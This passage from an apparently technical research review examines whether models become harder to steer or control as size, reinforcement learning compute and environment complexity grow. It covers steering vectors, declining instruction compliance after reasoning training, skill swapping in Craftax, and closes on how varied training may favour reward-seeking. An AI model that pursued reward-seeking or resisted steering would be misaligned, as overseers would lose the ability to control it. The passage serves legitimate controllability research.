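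The studies also tuned their interventions differently. Braun and colleagues picked middle-to-late layers by rule of thumb. Billa shows that this is risky, since a vector meant to turn "London" into "Paris" did nothing at the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B or OLMo-2-1B but worked at a later one. Ali and colleagues searched every layer but left larger vectors for future work. Deshpande and colleagues steered every layer of both models with the same ten coefficients and pooled the responses. The 32B model has more layers, so the same coefficient adds the vector more times. Xu and colleagues found that a combined score of this kind peaks at moderate strength. A model whose peak falls outside the tested range, or covers less of it, therefore gets a lower average even if its best setting is just as good.

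Raj's procedure would remove some of these differences. It picks the layer by the size of the behavioural effect, then picks the strength that gives the largest gain without exceeding a fixed loss on three capability tests, and finally checks the chosen setting on new data. Raj applied it only to four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, so the results cannot show a trend with size, but the pass rate depended strongly on the permitted loss. With a limit of one percentage point, 37.5% of the chosen settings passed the final check, compared with 72.7% at three points. A size study should therefore fix the limit before comparing models, and ideally report results at several limits.

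The steering method might also cause a decline. Replies to the forum post objected that adding one vector is the crudest technique available, and one commenter reported no clear limit for a different technique on Gemma 3 models from 270M to 12B. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (Feng, Li et al., 2026) gives some support to this objection. On yes/no questions, Llama 2 7B scored 70.5% unsteered and 73.7% with steering applied to the whole output of one attention head, a component with 128 dimensions. Steering just one of those dimensions gave 74.5%. That dimension was the best of 32 tried, so part of its lead is probably luck, but steering some others clearly made the answers worse. Adding a whole vector pushes helpful and harmful dimensions together, and a wider network has more of both.

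Single directions can still steer a large model. Billa cites Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), who found 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that act as linear directions and influence its behaviour. They studied only one model, so their result does not show how steering changes with scale.

### Merging models of different sizes

The closest evidence on how size affects composition comes from *model merging*. Engineers fine-tune copies of one model on different tasks, then combine the copies' weights, for example by averaging them, to try to get one model that can do all the tasks. Merging works poorly when the changes for one task undo those for another. This resembles interference between steering vectors, except that merging changes weights instead of activations.

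*What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (2024) compares merged PaLM-2 models, with up to 64 billion parameters, with the specialist models they were made from. Larger merged models generally performed better for every base model, merging method and number of specialists. The merged versions of the large instruction-tuned models did nearly as well as the specialists. The comparison with specialists matters because larger models do better at most tasks even without merging.

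*Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) covers a wider range of sizes but uses a less suitable measure. After merging nine specialists, the average prediction loss was 0.739 at 0.5B and 0.430 at 32B, a fall of 42%. If the specialists alone had losses of 0.70 and 0.38, merging would add 0.04 to the loss in the small model and 0.05 in the large one, so composition would be slightly worse at the larger size even though the merged loss fell. The paper also splits the loss into a floor, which remains no matter how many specialists are merged, and a part that shrinks as specialists are added. The floor falls steadily with size, but the second part is small at every size and falls little, if at all. Most of the improvement is therefore in the floor, which better base models would also lower. The claim that composition gets easier with size rests mainly on the PaLM-2 comparison.

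### How far the results carry over to reinforcement learning

None of these studies varies the amount of reinforcement learning. The Pythia models had none, and although the Llama 2 chat models all had some, Ali and colleagues could not change how much each size received. Changing that amount might therefore strengthen, cancel or reverse any of these trends.

Game-playing policies and language models also barely overlap in size. The maze network from the previous section has 3.5 million parameters, about a fiftieth of the smallest Pythia model. Hilton and colleagues found that the best network size for a given compute budget was usually smaller in reinforcement learning than in generative modelling, sometimes by several orders of magnitude. A trend measured between 7B and 70B parameters may not hold for game-playing policies.

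Language models and policies trained from scratch also differ in what they have to represent. A language model learns about owls, continents and moods from text, whether or not it is ever rewarded for using them. Reinforcement learning from scratch pushes a policy to learn only what helps it earn reward, so in a simple maze a wider network may not use its extra width. The argument about overlap between directions applies to any network, but it assumes that width is scarce, which may not be true in small environments.

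Hilton and colleagues have shown that size studies on such policies are feasible, but they warn that the best learning rate changes with size. When they varied network width, they kept the learning rate proportional to 1/√width. Without an adjustment like this, the larger policies might be badly trained, and a researcher could mistake the result for an effect of size on steering.

### Parameters or arithmetic per decision

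An exact parameter count depends on a choice of which parameters to include. Hilton and colleagues scaled up game-playing networks by widening them and by deepening them. For the deepened networks, they left the final dense layer out of the count. It would have made up between 16% and 90% of the parameters but at most 2% of the arithmetic. The best size for a given compute budget, measured in parameters, was significantly smaller for the deepened networks than for the widened ones. The two sets of results agreed much better when size was measured in FLOPs per forward pass, the arithmetic needed for one decision.

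Parameter count and compute differ because some layers use each weight many times. A convolutional layer with 32 input channels, 32 output channels and 3 × 3 filters has 9,216 weights (ignoring biases). It applies each one at every position of a 16 × 16 grid, which takes about 2.4 million multiplications. A dense layer with 2,048 inputs and 256 outputs has 524,288 weights and uses each one once. The dense layer has about 57 times as many parameters but does less than a quarter of the arithmetic.

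The choice matters more for mixture-of-experts models, which send each fragment of text through only a few of their many alternative blocks. Such a model might have 100 billion parameters but use only 10 billion at a time. If steering effects halve with every tenfold increase in size and this model responds like an ordinary 10B network, it will fit the trend when plotted at 10 billion parameters but look twice as steerable as expected at 100 billion. Braun and colleagues tested only dense models, which use all their weights every time, so their trend can't show which number to use. A steering vector could also change which blocks a mixture-of-experts model selects, and neither measure of size captures that.

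For steering, neither parameter count nor FLOPs matches the proposed mechanisms very closely. Overlap between features depends on width, and the chance for later layers to undo a vector depends on depth. Two policies with equal parameters and equal FLOPs can differ in both width and depth. A researcher could test the two mechanisms against each other by varying width and depth separately, but not by using a single series of larger models.

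## The case for reinforcement learning compute

Reinforcement learning trains a policy without changing its width or depth, so every checkpoint from a run has the same layers and the same number of activations. A researcher can therefore steer every checkpoint at the same place and compare the results, which isn't possible with models of different sizes.

The main argument for this axis is that it tracks the amount of reinforcement learning, whose effect on control is in question. The concern is that training on reward makes policies harder to steer. A trend in parameter count doesn't test this directly, because a large model may have had very little of that training. A language model before any reinforcement learning also provides a natural baseline for every later snapshot.

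Developers are rapidly increasing the compute they use for reinforcement learning. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) notes that OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold from o1 to o3, and that xAI made a similar increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4. DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one processor running for an hour) on reinforcement learning for R1-Zero. That was 3.75% of the compute used for pretraining, the earlier training on text, so reinforcement learning compute could grow more than 25-fold before it matched pretraining.

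### Choosing a unit

The number of environment steps measures how much experience an agent has had. This measure suits a maze agent, for which each step is one move, but a language model's step could be a fragment of text or a whole answer.

Gradient steps count updates to the weights, but the amount of experience behind each update varies. Most of Khatri and colleagues' runs used 768 answers per update. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026; not the *GenCtrl* group) collected 8,192 answers per training step, so 200 of its steps used as many answers as about 2,100 of Khatri and colleagues' updates.

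GPU-hours measure cost, which is usually what a developer has to budget, but they depend on the chip and the software. Khatri and colleagues first had the processors alternate between generating answers and training on them. When they ran both processes continuously, the processors were idle less often and the policy approached much the same performance ceiling sooner. Two snapshots taken at 5,000 GPU-hours, one from each schedule, have therefore had different amounts of training.

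FLOPs don't depend on idle time or chip speed, which is why Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) prefer them in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. But FLOP counts also include some arithmetic that teaches the policy nothing. In the algorithms these studies use, this happens when every attempt at a problem earns the same reward.

A fifth candidate is distance from the starting model, for instance the KL divergence between the old and new policies on the same inputs. If the learning rate were zero, compute would keep rising while this distance stayed at zero, which is arguably the right value for a question about control. Distance may also best predict whether a vector built before training will still work afterwards. But researchers can't set it directly, and two policies can move equally far in quite different directions. It is probably more useful as an extra measurement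 at every snapshot than as the axis.

### The sigmoid curve

Khatri and colleagues describe how a policy improves with compute C by the curve

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R(C) is the pass rate on 1,000 mathematics problems kept out of training, with 16 attempts at each. R₀ is the pass rate before reinforcement learning. A is the pass rate that the curve approaches with unlimited compute, so A − R₀ is the total possible gain. C_mid is the compute at which the policy has made half of that gain, and B sets how sharply the curve rises around that point.

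Suppose B = 2 and C_mid = 2,000 GPU-hours. The share of the gain reached after C hours is then 1/(1 + (2,000/C)²), which is 0.5 at 2,000 hours, 0.9 at 6,000 and 0.99 at 20,000. Continuing to 100,000 hours takes five times as much compute as stopping at 20,000 and adds less than 1% of the gain.

Compute can keep rising after competence has stopped improving, so a compute axis separates control lost while the policy was still improving from control lost afterwards. If a steering vector's effect halves between 2,000 and 6,000 hours, the policy has also become much better, and the loss may be a tradeoff for that improvement. If the effect halves between 20,000 and 100,000 hours instead, the policy has become less controllable with almost no gain in competence, and the developer could have stopped earlier. An axis based on scores would put all the late snapshots at nearly the same point, and so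 would intrinsic performance, which is computed from the score.

The curve has predicted long training runs well. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on their experiments, mostly with an 8-billion-parameter model. For their largest run, they fitted the curve to the scores between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, then kept training to 100,000. The fitted curve had a ceiling of 0.645, and the later scores followed it closely. A power law fitted to the same data put the ceiling at 1.0, a perfect score. In three repeats of a smaller run, the curve's fitted ceiling varied by at most 0.015.

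### Short runs and different starting models

Few researchers can afford to reach the plateau. Cheng and colleagues compare the sigmoid with a log-linear law that has no plateau:

R(C) = R₀ + b·log(C/C_ref)

Here b is the gain per unit of log compute, and C_ref is the compute at which the line passes through R₀. They trained one copy of Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics and another on mathematics and code, each for 200 steps. After fitting both laws, they extended the runs to 350 steps, nearly twice the compute. Both laws predicted the later mathematics scores and the average scores well but were less reliable for coding and planning. The mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line, while the mixed run bent towards a plateau, so the line increasingly overestimated its scores.

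The two laws are hard to tell apart because a short stretch of a sigmoid looks straight. In the example above, take the line tangent to the curve at 2,000 hours. At 4,000 hours the line gives 85% of the gain and the curve gives 80%, but at 20,000 hours the line gives 165%.

The choice of unit also affects these fits. The models' answers grew longer during training, so later steps took more GPU-hours. The log-linear slopes were about 1.3 to 1.5 times as steep against steps as against GPU-hours. For the mixed run on one coding benchmark, the same scores gave a fitted ceiling of 0.485 against GPU-hours and 0.380 against steps. Within one run, all measures of training increase together, so switching between them can change the steepness of a steering trend but not its sign. In comparisons between runs, switching can change the sign too.

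The same amount of reinforcement learning compute can also affect different starting models differently. Shen and colleagues pretrained small language models on human chess games, taught them to write out possible continuations before moving, and then ran reinforcement learning on puzzles, rewarding them only if every move was right. They tried 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning. A model's loss on unseen human games, measured before reinforcement learning, predicted its puzzle score after a given amount of reinforcement learning. Models with lower loss scored higher, with a rank correlation of magnitude 0.93 at 10¹⁶ FLOPs of reinforcement learning and 0.99 at 10²⁰. Models pretrained on more games also gained more from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. The same pattern appeared in a 1-billion-parameter mathematics model branched at 14 points in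 its pretraining.

A study that gives several starting models the same reinforcement learning budget may measure differences that come from pretraining. Branching every policy from a single starting model, or varying pretraining separately, is safer. Under Shen and colleagues' fitted law, the best share of the total budget for reinforcement learning rises as the total grows, from about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model to 28% for a 680-million-parameter one, which is another reason to expect larger reinforcement learning doses.

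### Why more training might weaken steering

None of those curves involves a measure of control, but the studies contain some clues about what reinforcement learning does to a policy's options.

More reinforcement learning may mainly sharpen the policy's existing preferences, for instance by squaring the odds of every favoured action. A steering vector that shifts the log-odds by the same amount as before would then change the policy's behaviour less, as it would in a larger model that already refuses almost every time.

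Shen and colleagues tested for this kind of sharpening in chess. The policies became sharper on average during training, but a single exponent fitted the change only moderately well, and the amount of sharpening varied a lot between positions. On hard puzzles, training sometimes moved a correct move that had less than a 5% probability into the top three, and sometimes made the policy more likely to play a wrong move it already favoured.

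Cheng and colleagues compared whole solutions, taking 16 answers from the original model and 16 from the mathematics-trained one on each of 240 questions. They used a language model to group the answers by method. The average number of distinct methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, although 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a method that was absent from the original model's 16. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to reduce the number of methods a model readily uses, on average, while adding a few new ones. If steering works best when it selects among things a model already does readily, as the size studies suggested, this is a reason to expect weaker steering after reinforcement learning, but that still needs a direct test.

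### Instruction following after reasoning training

The most direct evidence of a loss of controllability comes from tests of instruction following. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark called MathIF. Each of its 420 prompts combines a mathematics problem, from primary school to competition level, with one to three requirements that a program can check, such as answering without commas or ending with a set phrase. The best of the 23 reasoning models tested met all the requirements on only 50.7% of prompts.

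That comparison mixes many kinds of training, so Fu and colleagues also trained four models on about 40,000 mathematics problems. The table shows the share of prompts on which each model met every requirement, and its average score on mathematics benchmarks.

| Starting model | Before | After RL | After RL with a format reward | Mathematics, before and after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.0% | 9.5% | 11.0% | 1.2 → 14.6 |
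| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.0% | 10.5% | 14.5% | 13.6 → 28.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 9.3% | 8.3% | 7.6% | 18.9 → 24.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 9.8% | 7.9% | 7.9% | 20.7 → 32.6 |

Compliance fell in all four models after plain reinforcement learning, by 2, 23, 4 and 8 prompts out of 420, but only the drop of 23 is clearly larger than chance would explain. The models followed few of the instructions to begin with, so compliance had little room to fall. Training the 7B model to imitate long worked solutions lowered its compliance further, to 7.9%, so the drop isn't specific to reinforcement learning.

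Cheng and colleagues found a similar pattern on IFEval, a general test of instruction following, where the models started with higher scores. Reinforcement learning on mathematics lowered Qwen3-14B-Base's score from 66.2% to 59.6%, and reinforcement learning on mathematics and code lowered it to 56.7%. Gemma-3-12B-IT, which had already had instruction training, fell only from 69.3% to 68.1%. Imitation again reduced scores far more, to 22.0% for Qwen and 23.9% for Gemma.

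Long outputs account for some of the loss in compliance. In three models that Fu and colleagues examined, compliance fell as the written reasoning got longer. That pattern alone is weak evidence that length itself lowers compliance, because harder problems produce longer reasoning and also have lower compliance. But when they forced one model to keep reasoning by adding "Wait" each time it would have stopped, it also met a smaller share of the requirements.

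A further experiment varied the limit on answer length during reinforcement learning. It started from a 1.5B reasoning model that met every requirement on 17.1% of prompts. With a limit of about 1,000 tokens (fragments of text), compliance rose to 19.0% while the mathematics score fell from 36.1 to 28.7. With a limit of about 8,000, compliance fell to 14.3% and the mathematics score rose to 39.8. Longer answers take more compute, so the 8,000-token run also used more of it. Still, the 1,000-token run suggests that reinforcement learning need not reduce compliance.

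Some of the lost control is also easy to recover. When Fu and colleagues repeated the requirements at the end of the reasoning, Qwen3-32B's instruction-following score rose from 43.8% to 59.3%, although its share of correct answers dropped from 70.0% to 63.8%. Its failures came partly from the position of the instructions, which is a milder problem than an inability to comply.

All of this evidence compares a model before and after training, or under different length limits. None of it tracks compliance over a single run, so it doesn't show whether compliance drops early, declines steadily or starts to fall on the plateau.

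### Steering vectors that reproduce the gain

Results from experiments with activations are more hopeful. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) froze all of a model's weights, added one vector after each layer, and trained only those vectors with ordinary reinforcement learning. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers of width 4,096, so this method trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 8 billion. The table gives accuracy after training and testing on MATH, a set of competition problems. The last column is the vectors' gain as a share of the gain from training all the weights.

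| Model | Before | All weights | Vectors only | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5% | 44.5% | 51.4% | 116% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.7% | 70.4% | 65.3% | 88% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.8% | 27.4% | 22.1% | 80% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 32.5% | 52.4% | 50.8% | 92% |

Across every pairing of training and test set, the steering vectors scored between 6.9 points below and 7.9 points above full training. Simple steering can therefore achieve much of the gain from reinforcement learning on these tasks.

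Some of that gain is shallow. The reward required a particular answer format, and two of the models started near zero, so part of their improvement may have been learning to present an answer. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) trained a vector at one layer at a time. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the last-layer vector alone closed more than half of the gap to full training, mostly by making the model begin its answer with "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of that vector's gain. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the last-layer vector closed much less of the gap.

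A larger limitation for the question of control is that these experiments don't test whether the fully trained policy will still respond to a new vector. They steer a model that has not had the reinforcement learning in question towards the behaviour of one that has. A policy could be easy to steer in the direction that reward favours but hard to steer back.

The 2026 study comes closer by testing whether vectors can be reused between related models that differ in their later training. Vectors trained on a base model gave its instruction-tuned version 94% of the gain from that version's own vectors in Qwen2.5-1.5B, 55% in Qwen2.5-7B and 74% in Llama 3.1 8B. In the other direction, the figures were 38%, 36% and 28%. One transfer, from the mathematics version of Qwen2.5-7B to the instruction-tuned one, made the model worse. Old vectors can evidently keep some of their effect after further training,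 but the models differ by more than reinforcement learning, and the test does not include a series of models trained with different amounts of it.

### Low-rank changes in robot policies

*The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) studies robot policies that take in camera images and a written instruction. These policies start from random noise and refine it into a movement over a few rounds. A component the paper calls the Timestep Modules signals the current round to the rest of the network. In the policy π0.5, it does this by rescaling activations and adding a "shift vector" to them. The scaling and the shift vector don't depend on the image or the instruction, so the shift vector acts much like a steering vector that changes from round to round.

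Reinforcement learning made low-rank changes to these modules. Oh and colleagues needed 6 to 30 independent directions to capture 95% of the change in each weight matrix after reinforcement learning, compared with 250 to 650 after imitation. However, imitation restricted to the same few rounds also produced low-rank changes, so the cause seems to be the fixed schedule of rounds rather than the reward.

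To see how much these changes matter, they put parts of the trained policy back to their earlier state. The table shows success rates.

| Policy and benchmark | Before RL | After RL | Only Timestep changes kept | Only other changes kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO | 87.7% | 96.5% | 95.1% | 90.5% |
| π0.5, ManiSkill | 42.2% | 89.1% | 87.5% | 49.4% |
| π0.5, MetaWorld | 42.8% | 69.2% | 69.6% | 54.6% |
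| π0.5, CALVIN | 61.8% | 87.7% | 87.0% | 62.7% |
| GR00T N1.5, LIBERO | 54.4% | 90.3% | 61.3% | 57.9% |
| GR00T N1.6, LIBERO-Spatial | 75.6% | 85.0% | 84.8% | 84.6% |

For π0.5, the Timestep changes alone keep between 84% and all of the gain. The two GR00T policies differ on the interference measure defined earlier. In N1.5, the two sets of changes add 6.9 and 3.5 points separately but 35.9 together, an interference of +25.5. In N1.6, they add 9.2 and 9.0 points separately but only 9.4 together, an interference of −8.8, because either set alone is nearly enough. These results come from editing weights, and two policies are too few to establish a trend, but they show that reinforcement learning can produce changes that depend on each other or duplicate each other. How two interventions combine might depend on which kind of change is present.

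Oh and colleagues also steered π0.5 after reinforcement learning, and theirs is the only one of these studies to apply new steering to the finished policy. Whenever the policy's activations strayed from the average for successful attempts, the researchers nudged them along one of the shift directions. Success rose by 2.0 to 4.0 points on five benchmarks, including from 86.7% to 90.0% on LIBERO-Spatial, while random vectors of the same size gave little or no improvement. The reported rates are all consistent with a test of 150 attempts, in which case two points is three extra successes. The policy evidently still responds to steering, at least towards the goal it was rewarded for, but steering it towards a different goal would be a harder test.

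### Equal compute under different recipes

A sceptic can object that equal compute under two training recipes gives different policies. In Khatri and colleagues' setup, one group of processors writes answers and another updates the weights. The two run slightly different code, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same text, and the training algorithm is sensitive to the ratio of these probabilities. Computing the final layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling of their basic recipe from 0.52 to 0.61, a gap that extra compute could not have closed. The same fix made little difference to the 8B model once they had adopted their other improvements, so the effect of one change depends on the rest of the recipe.

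Controllability also varies with the training recipe. In the MathIF experiments, a small added reward for marking off the reasoning from the answer recovered 17 of the 23 prompts that the 7B model had lost. Cheng and colleagues' two Qwen runs had the same number of steps, but their IFEval scores differed by about three points.

The objection is a good reason not to put runs from different laboratories on one compute axis. It is much weaker against snapshots from a single run, because they share a recipe. Repeating the series of snapshots under a second recipe would show whether a trend in steering is general. Researchers could match the two series by the share of the gain reached, to compare policies at the same stage of learning.

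Compute already combines network size with experience, and within a single run it can also rise together with problem difficulty and answer length. Khatri and colleagues' recipe permanently drops any problem that the policy solves at least 90% of the time, so later compute goes to harder problems. Cheng and colleagues' models wrote longer answers as training went on. Since longer reasoning can weaken compliance by itself, instruction following might decline during a run even if the policy's response to instructions at any given length never changed. A researcher could check for this by testing every snapshot with the same limit on reasoning length. The limit could be imposed as Khatri and colleagues do, by interrupting long reasoning to tell the model that time is up and it should answer.

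## The case for environment complexity

The training environment determines which behaviors earn reward, while network size and compute limit what a policy can learn. The maze network described earlier pursued two goals, the cheese and the top-right corner, because the cheese was always near that corner during training. If the cheese could have appeared anywhere in the maze, heading for the corner would have earned no extra reward, and the network would probably have learned one goal instead of two, even with the same parameter count and training length.

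A large network trained in a trivial environment may have no goals worth combining. Hilton and colleagues trained some networks in an environment that shows a random handwritten digit at each step and gives a reward of 1 for the correct label. No action affects which digit comes next, so planning or weighing one aim against another would not increase the reward, however large the network. Steering such a network from answering "3" to answering "8" would teach a researcher little about how goals combine.

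Training in a more complex environment can give an agent more behavior to steer. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) trained agents with a simple memory in ForageWorld, a game in which they must explore, remember where food is and survive in randomly generated arenas. The agents developed structured exploration, a memory for food patches and a form of planning, although their design included no planner. If such abilities appear only when the environment requires them, a steering trend measured in one environment may not hold in another. Testing whether the abilities depend on the environment would require training the same network in a simpler one and looking for them there.

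### What "complexity" could count

People use "complexity" for at least five different properties of an environment.

| Property | A possible count | A weakness of the count |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct levels | Number of different mazes or game levels in training | Levels may differ only in ways that don't matter |
| Difficulty | Failure rate of a fixed reference policy | Depends on the reference policy |
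| Skills | Number of separately scored achievements | Several achievements may need the same skill |
| Conflicting rewards | Number of pairs in which learning to earn one reward lowers the other | Can change during training |
| Observation size | Number of values the policy receives at each step | Many of the values may be irrelevant |

The number of levels can be a poor measure of environment complexity. The maze network trained on 100,000 mazes, but the position of the cheese, the feature that mattered most for its goals, barely varied between them. Changing the number of levels also changes how long the network trains on each one. Over 200 million training steps, the network spent an average of 2,000 steps on each maze. With only 100 mazes, it would have spent 2 million on each and might have memorised routes without representing the cheese at all. To test this, a researcher could train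 copies of one network on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 levels for the same number of steps, then steer them all on new levels.

Observation size and the number of skills can also rank environments differently. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained policies in StarPilot, the shooting game, and in Craftax, where an agent crafts equipment, fights enemies and descends through a dungeon. At a budget of 10¹⁸ FLOPs, the best network for Craftax did about one-fourteenth as much arithmetic per frame as the best one for StarPilot, although Craftax has far more skills to learn. One likely reason is that the Craftax agent received a symbolic map instead of an image. The two networks also had different designs, so observation size may not explain the whole gap.

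### The size reversal in Craftax

Zheng and colleagues compared two network sizes in Craftax at several compute budgets. The larger network did better at 10¹⁴ FLOPs, worse at 3 × 10¹⁴ and better again at 10¹⁵. Researchers usually expect the best network size to grow steadily with compute, so the middle result is surprising.

Zheng and colleagues conjecture that the cause is a quirk in the game's rules. On most levels, the agent must defeat eight enemies to unlock the door to the next level. On the first level, the door to the dungeon is always open, so fighting earns reward but isn't necessary. That door is in the middle of a mountain, behind stone, and reaching it is harder to learn than fighting.

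On this account, the agent first learns to fight, then stops fighting once it discovers that entering the dungeon earns more reward. The network can then reuse some of its combat capacity for path-finding, so the new skill doesn't require a larger network. With a fixed compute budget, a network that does four times as much arithmetic per frame trains on a quarter as many frames. As long as extra capacity helps little, the smaller network does better because it gets more experience. Presumably the larger one does better again when the agent has to keep more skills at once.

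Zheng and colleagues connect this to *ray interference*, described by Schaul and colleagues in 2019, in which one source of reward suppresses the learning signal from another early in training. This can happen because a policy generates its own training data. An agent that mostly fights gets plenty of practice at fighting and little in the dungeon. When it switches to the dungeon, it stops practicing fighting, and training no longer maintains that skill.

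The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula for a similar feedback effect in language models. With each batch of training, a behaviour gains log-weight

Δθ = κη · π · Ā

where π is the fraction of attempts that show the behaviour, Ā is their average advantage (how much better than average they score, on a normalised scale), and κη is a constant of the training recipe. A behaviour in 50% of attempts with an advantage of 0.2 gains 0.1κη. One in 1% of attempts with an advantage of 2 gains only 0.02κη. The common behaviour therefore grows five times as fast, even though the rare one has ten times the advantage. In that report, frequency and advantage together predicted how behaviours would change more accurately than starting frequency alone. Zheng and colleagues used a different training algorithm, so the formula only illustrates what may have happened in Craftax.

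The agents' achievements fit the conjecture. Up to 10¹⁴ FLOPs, agents of both sizes rarely entered the dungeon and improved mainly at fighting. At 3 × 10¹⁴ they entered the dungeon and avoided fights. The switch happened at about the same time as the reversal, but that doesn't show that it caused the reversal. A direct test would be to lock the first door until the agent has defeated eight enemies, as on the other levels. If the conjecture is right, the reversal should shrink or disappear. Zheng and colleagues also note that other training algorithms may behave differently.

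The reversal didn't affect the longer trend. The best network size grew as compute to the power of 0.43 in Craftax and 0.44 in StarPilot. Zheng and colleagues fitted both laws to compute budgets from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ FLOPs, and the Craftax law predicted the best size at 10¹⁸ FLOPs to within 3%. But a study limited to smaller budgets could have found either a positive or a negative effect of network size.

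### Steering a policy that swaps skills

A policy that swaps one skill for another can make composition look better than it is. Suppose a researcher builds one vector for fighting and one for entering the dungeon. At 10¹⁴ FLOPs the dungeon vector does almost nothing because the agent can't get in yet, and at 3 × 10¹⁴ the fighting vector may do almost nothing. In both cases, applying both vectors could have about the same effect as applying only the one that works. Interference would then be close to zero, which normally counts as good composition, even though the policy never had two working skills to combine at the same time. A study should therefore report the effect of each vector alone and exclude pairs in which one has no effect.

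The agent at 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs may have lost the ability to fight, or it may just have stopped using it. Achievement rates can't distinguish these possibilities because they record only what the agent does, but steering might. If a steering vector restores competent fighting, the skill was still in the network, but if the steered agent approaches enemies and loses, the skill has probably decayed. If the network reuses its capacity, as conjectured, at least some of the ability has been lost.

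Skill swapping doesn't have to be permanent. *Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax* (Cornelisse, 2026) describes a 14-million-parameter policy that reached 71% of the maximum return after 20 billion training steps. It crafts armour, casts fireballs and defeats enemies down to the sixth dungeon level, so it both fights and descends. A researcher who tested composition only during a swap could underestimate what the same training would later produce.

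### Easy and hard modes in Procgen

Making a game harder doesn't necessarily change how policies scale. Hilton and colleagues trained policies in the easy and hard modes of three games from Procgen, a set of games with randomly generated levels. They fitted each case with

I^(−β) = (N_c/N)^(α_N) + (E_c/E)^(α_E)

where I is intrinsic performance, N is parameter count and E is the number of environment interactions. The exponents α_N and α_E determine how quickly performance improves with size and with experience, and the other constants come from the fit. The difficulty mode had no obvious effect on these exponents. The two modes of a game tended to have exponents closer to each other's than to those of other games.

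Hilton and colleagues suggest that this is because much of the learning in Procgen consists of recognising objects on the screen, which look similar in both modes. They also suspect that people call a game easy if a near-perfect score takes little compute, even when the last few points take much more.

The Procgen and Craftax results are compatible. The Procgen modes mostly require the same skills at different levels of difficulty, whereas in Craftax the agent must divide its time between two sources of reward. The Procgen law also holds only after an initial period of training, and a reversal as early as the one in Craftax might fall within that period.

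The Procgen result also has limits. If the hard mode needed ten times as much experience to reach every level of skill, the exponents would be the same in both modes, even though the hard mode would need far more compute. The exponents are also uncertain, partly because Hilton and colleagues took snapshots from single runs instead of tuning a separate run for each budget. They also didn't vary the number of training levels. Still, a researcher looking for an effect of complexity on steering would probably do better to vary the conflict between rewards than the difficulty setting.

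### Harder problems at test time

Researchers can also vary complexity without new training by giving the same policy harder problems. *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models follow instructions about the reasoning they write before answering, such as to reason in French or without commas. Its 300 prompts combine six kinds of instruction with questions from five datasets, ranging from primary-school arithmetic to competition mathematics and graduate-level science.

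The six models followed these instructions on 15.6% of prompts on average, and the best model followed them on 25.0%. When the same instructions applied to the main answer instead, the average was 57.3%.

Kwon and colleagues measured how easy each question set was for a model by the model's accuracy on it. All six models tended to comply less on the sets where their accuracy was lower. The correlation between accuracy and compliance ranged from 0.387 to 0.863, and it stayed positive for every model after adjustment for reasoning length. Each correlation rests on only five question sets, so even 0.863 just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The fact that all six models show the same trend is better evidence, although they all answered the same questions.

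Compliance in main answers also seems to fall as problems get harder. On primary-school arithmetic, Qwen3-235B followed instructions 69.8 percentage points more often in its main answer than in its reasoning. On problems from the AIME mathematics competition, the gap was only 26.2 points. Compliance in its reasoning was probably no higher on the harder problems, in which case compliance in its main answers fell by at least about 44 points.

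These results suggest that harder problems weaken control at test time, just as larger mazes weakened retargeting. They don't show that training on harder problems makes a policy less controllable. Training can raise compliance. After GPT-OSS-20B was trained on 238 examples of compliant reasoning, its compliance rose from 11% to 27% and its accuracy fell from 77% to 73%. With another 715 examples, compliance reached 44% and accuracy fell to 68%.

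### Varied training and general strategies

The variety of training environments may also affect which strategies a policy learns. *Physics of RL*, a forum post built around a toy model, proposes that more diverse reinforcement learning makes *reward-seeking* more likely. A reward-seeking model works out what will score well and does that, which can work in many different environments.

A simplified calculation shows why this might happen. Suppose a strategy doubles in weight for every 1,000 episodes in which it is useful, and training lasts 12,000 episodes. In a single environment, a local skill and a general strategy both double 12 times, so a general strategy that starts out 1,000 times rarer stays 1,000 times rarer. If the same episodes are spread evenly over six environments, each local skill doubles only twice, while the general strategy still doubles 12 times. The general strategy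 therefore gains a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, on each local skill and just overtakes it. Under the Beam formula, rare behaviours also spread more slowly, so overtaking would take more variety than these six environments provide.

The toy model in *Physics of RL* has a similar tradeoff. The less likely reward-seeking is before training, the more diverse the training must be for reward-seeking to prevail. The boundary between the two outcomes is roughly a straight line on logarithmic axes, so each tenfold drop in the starting probability multiplies the required diversity by about the same factor.

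Testing this in real training requires a way to measure what makes a trait spread. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework that quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more common. Researchers could use it to compare the pressures towards reward-seeking in narrow and varied training runs.

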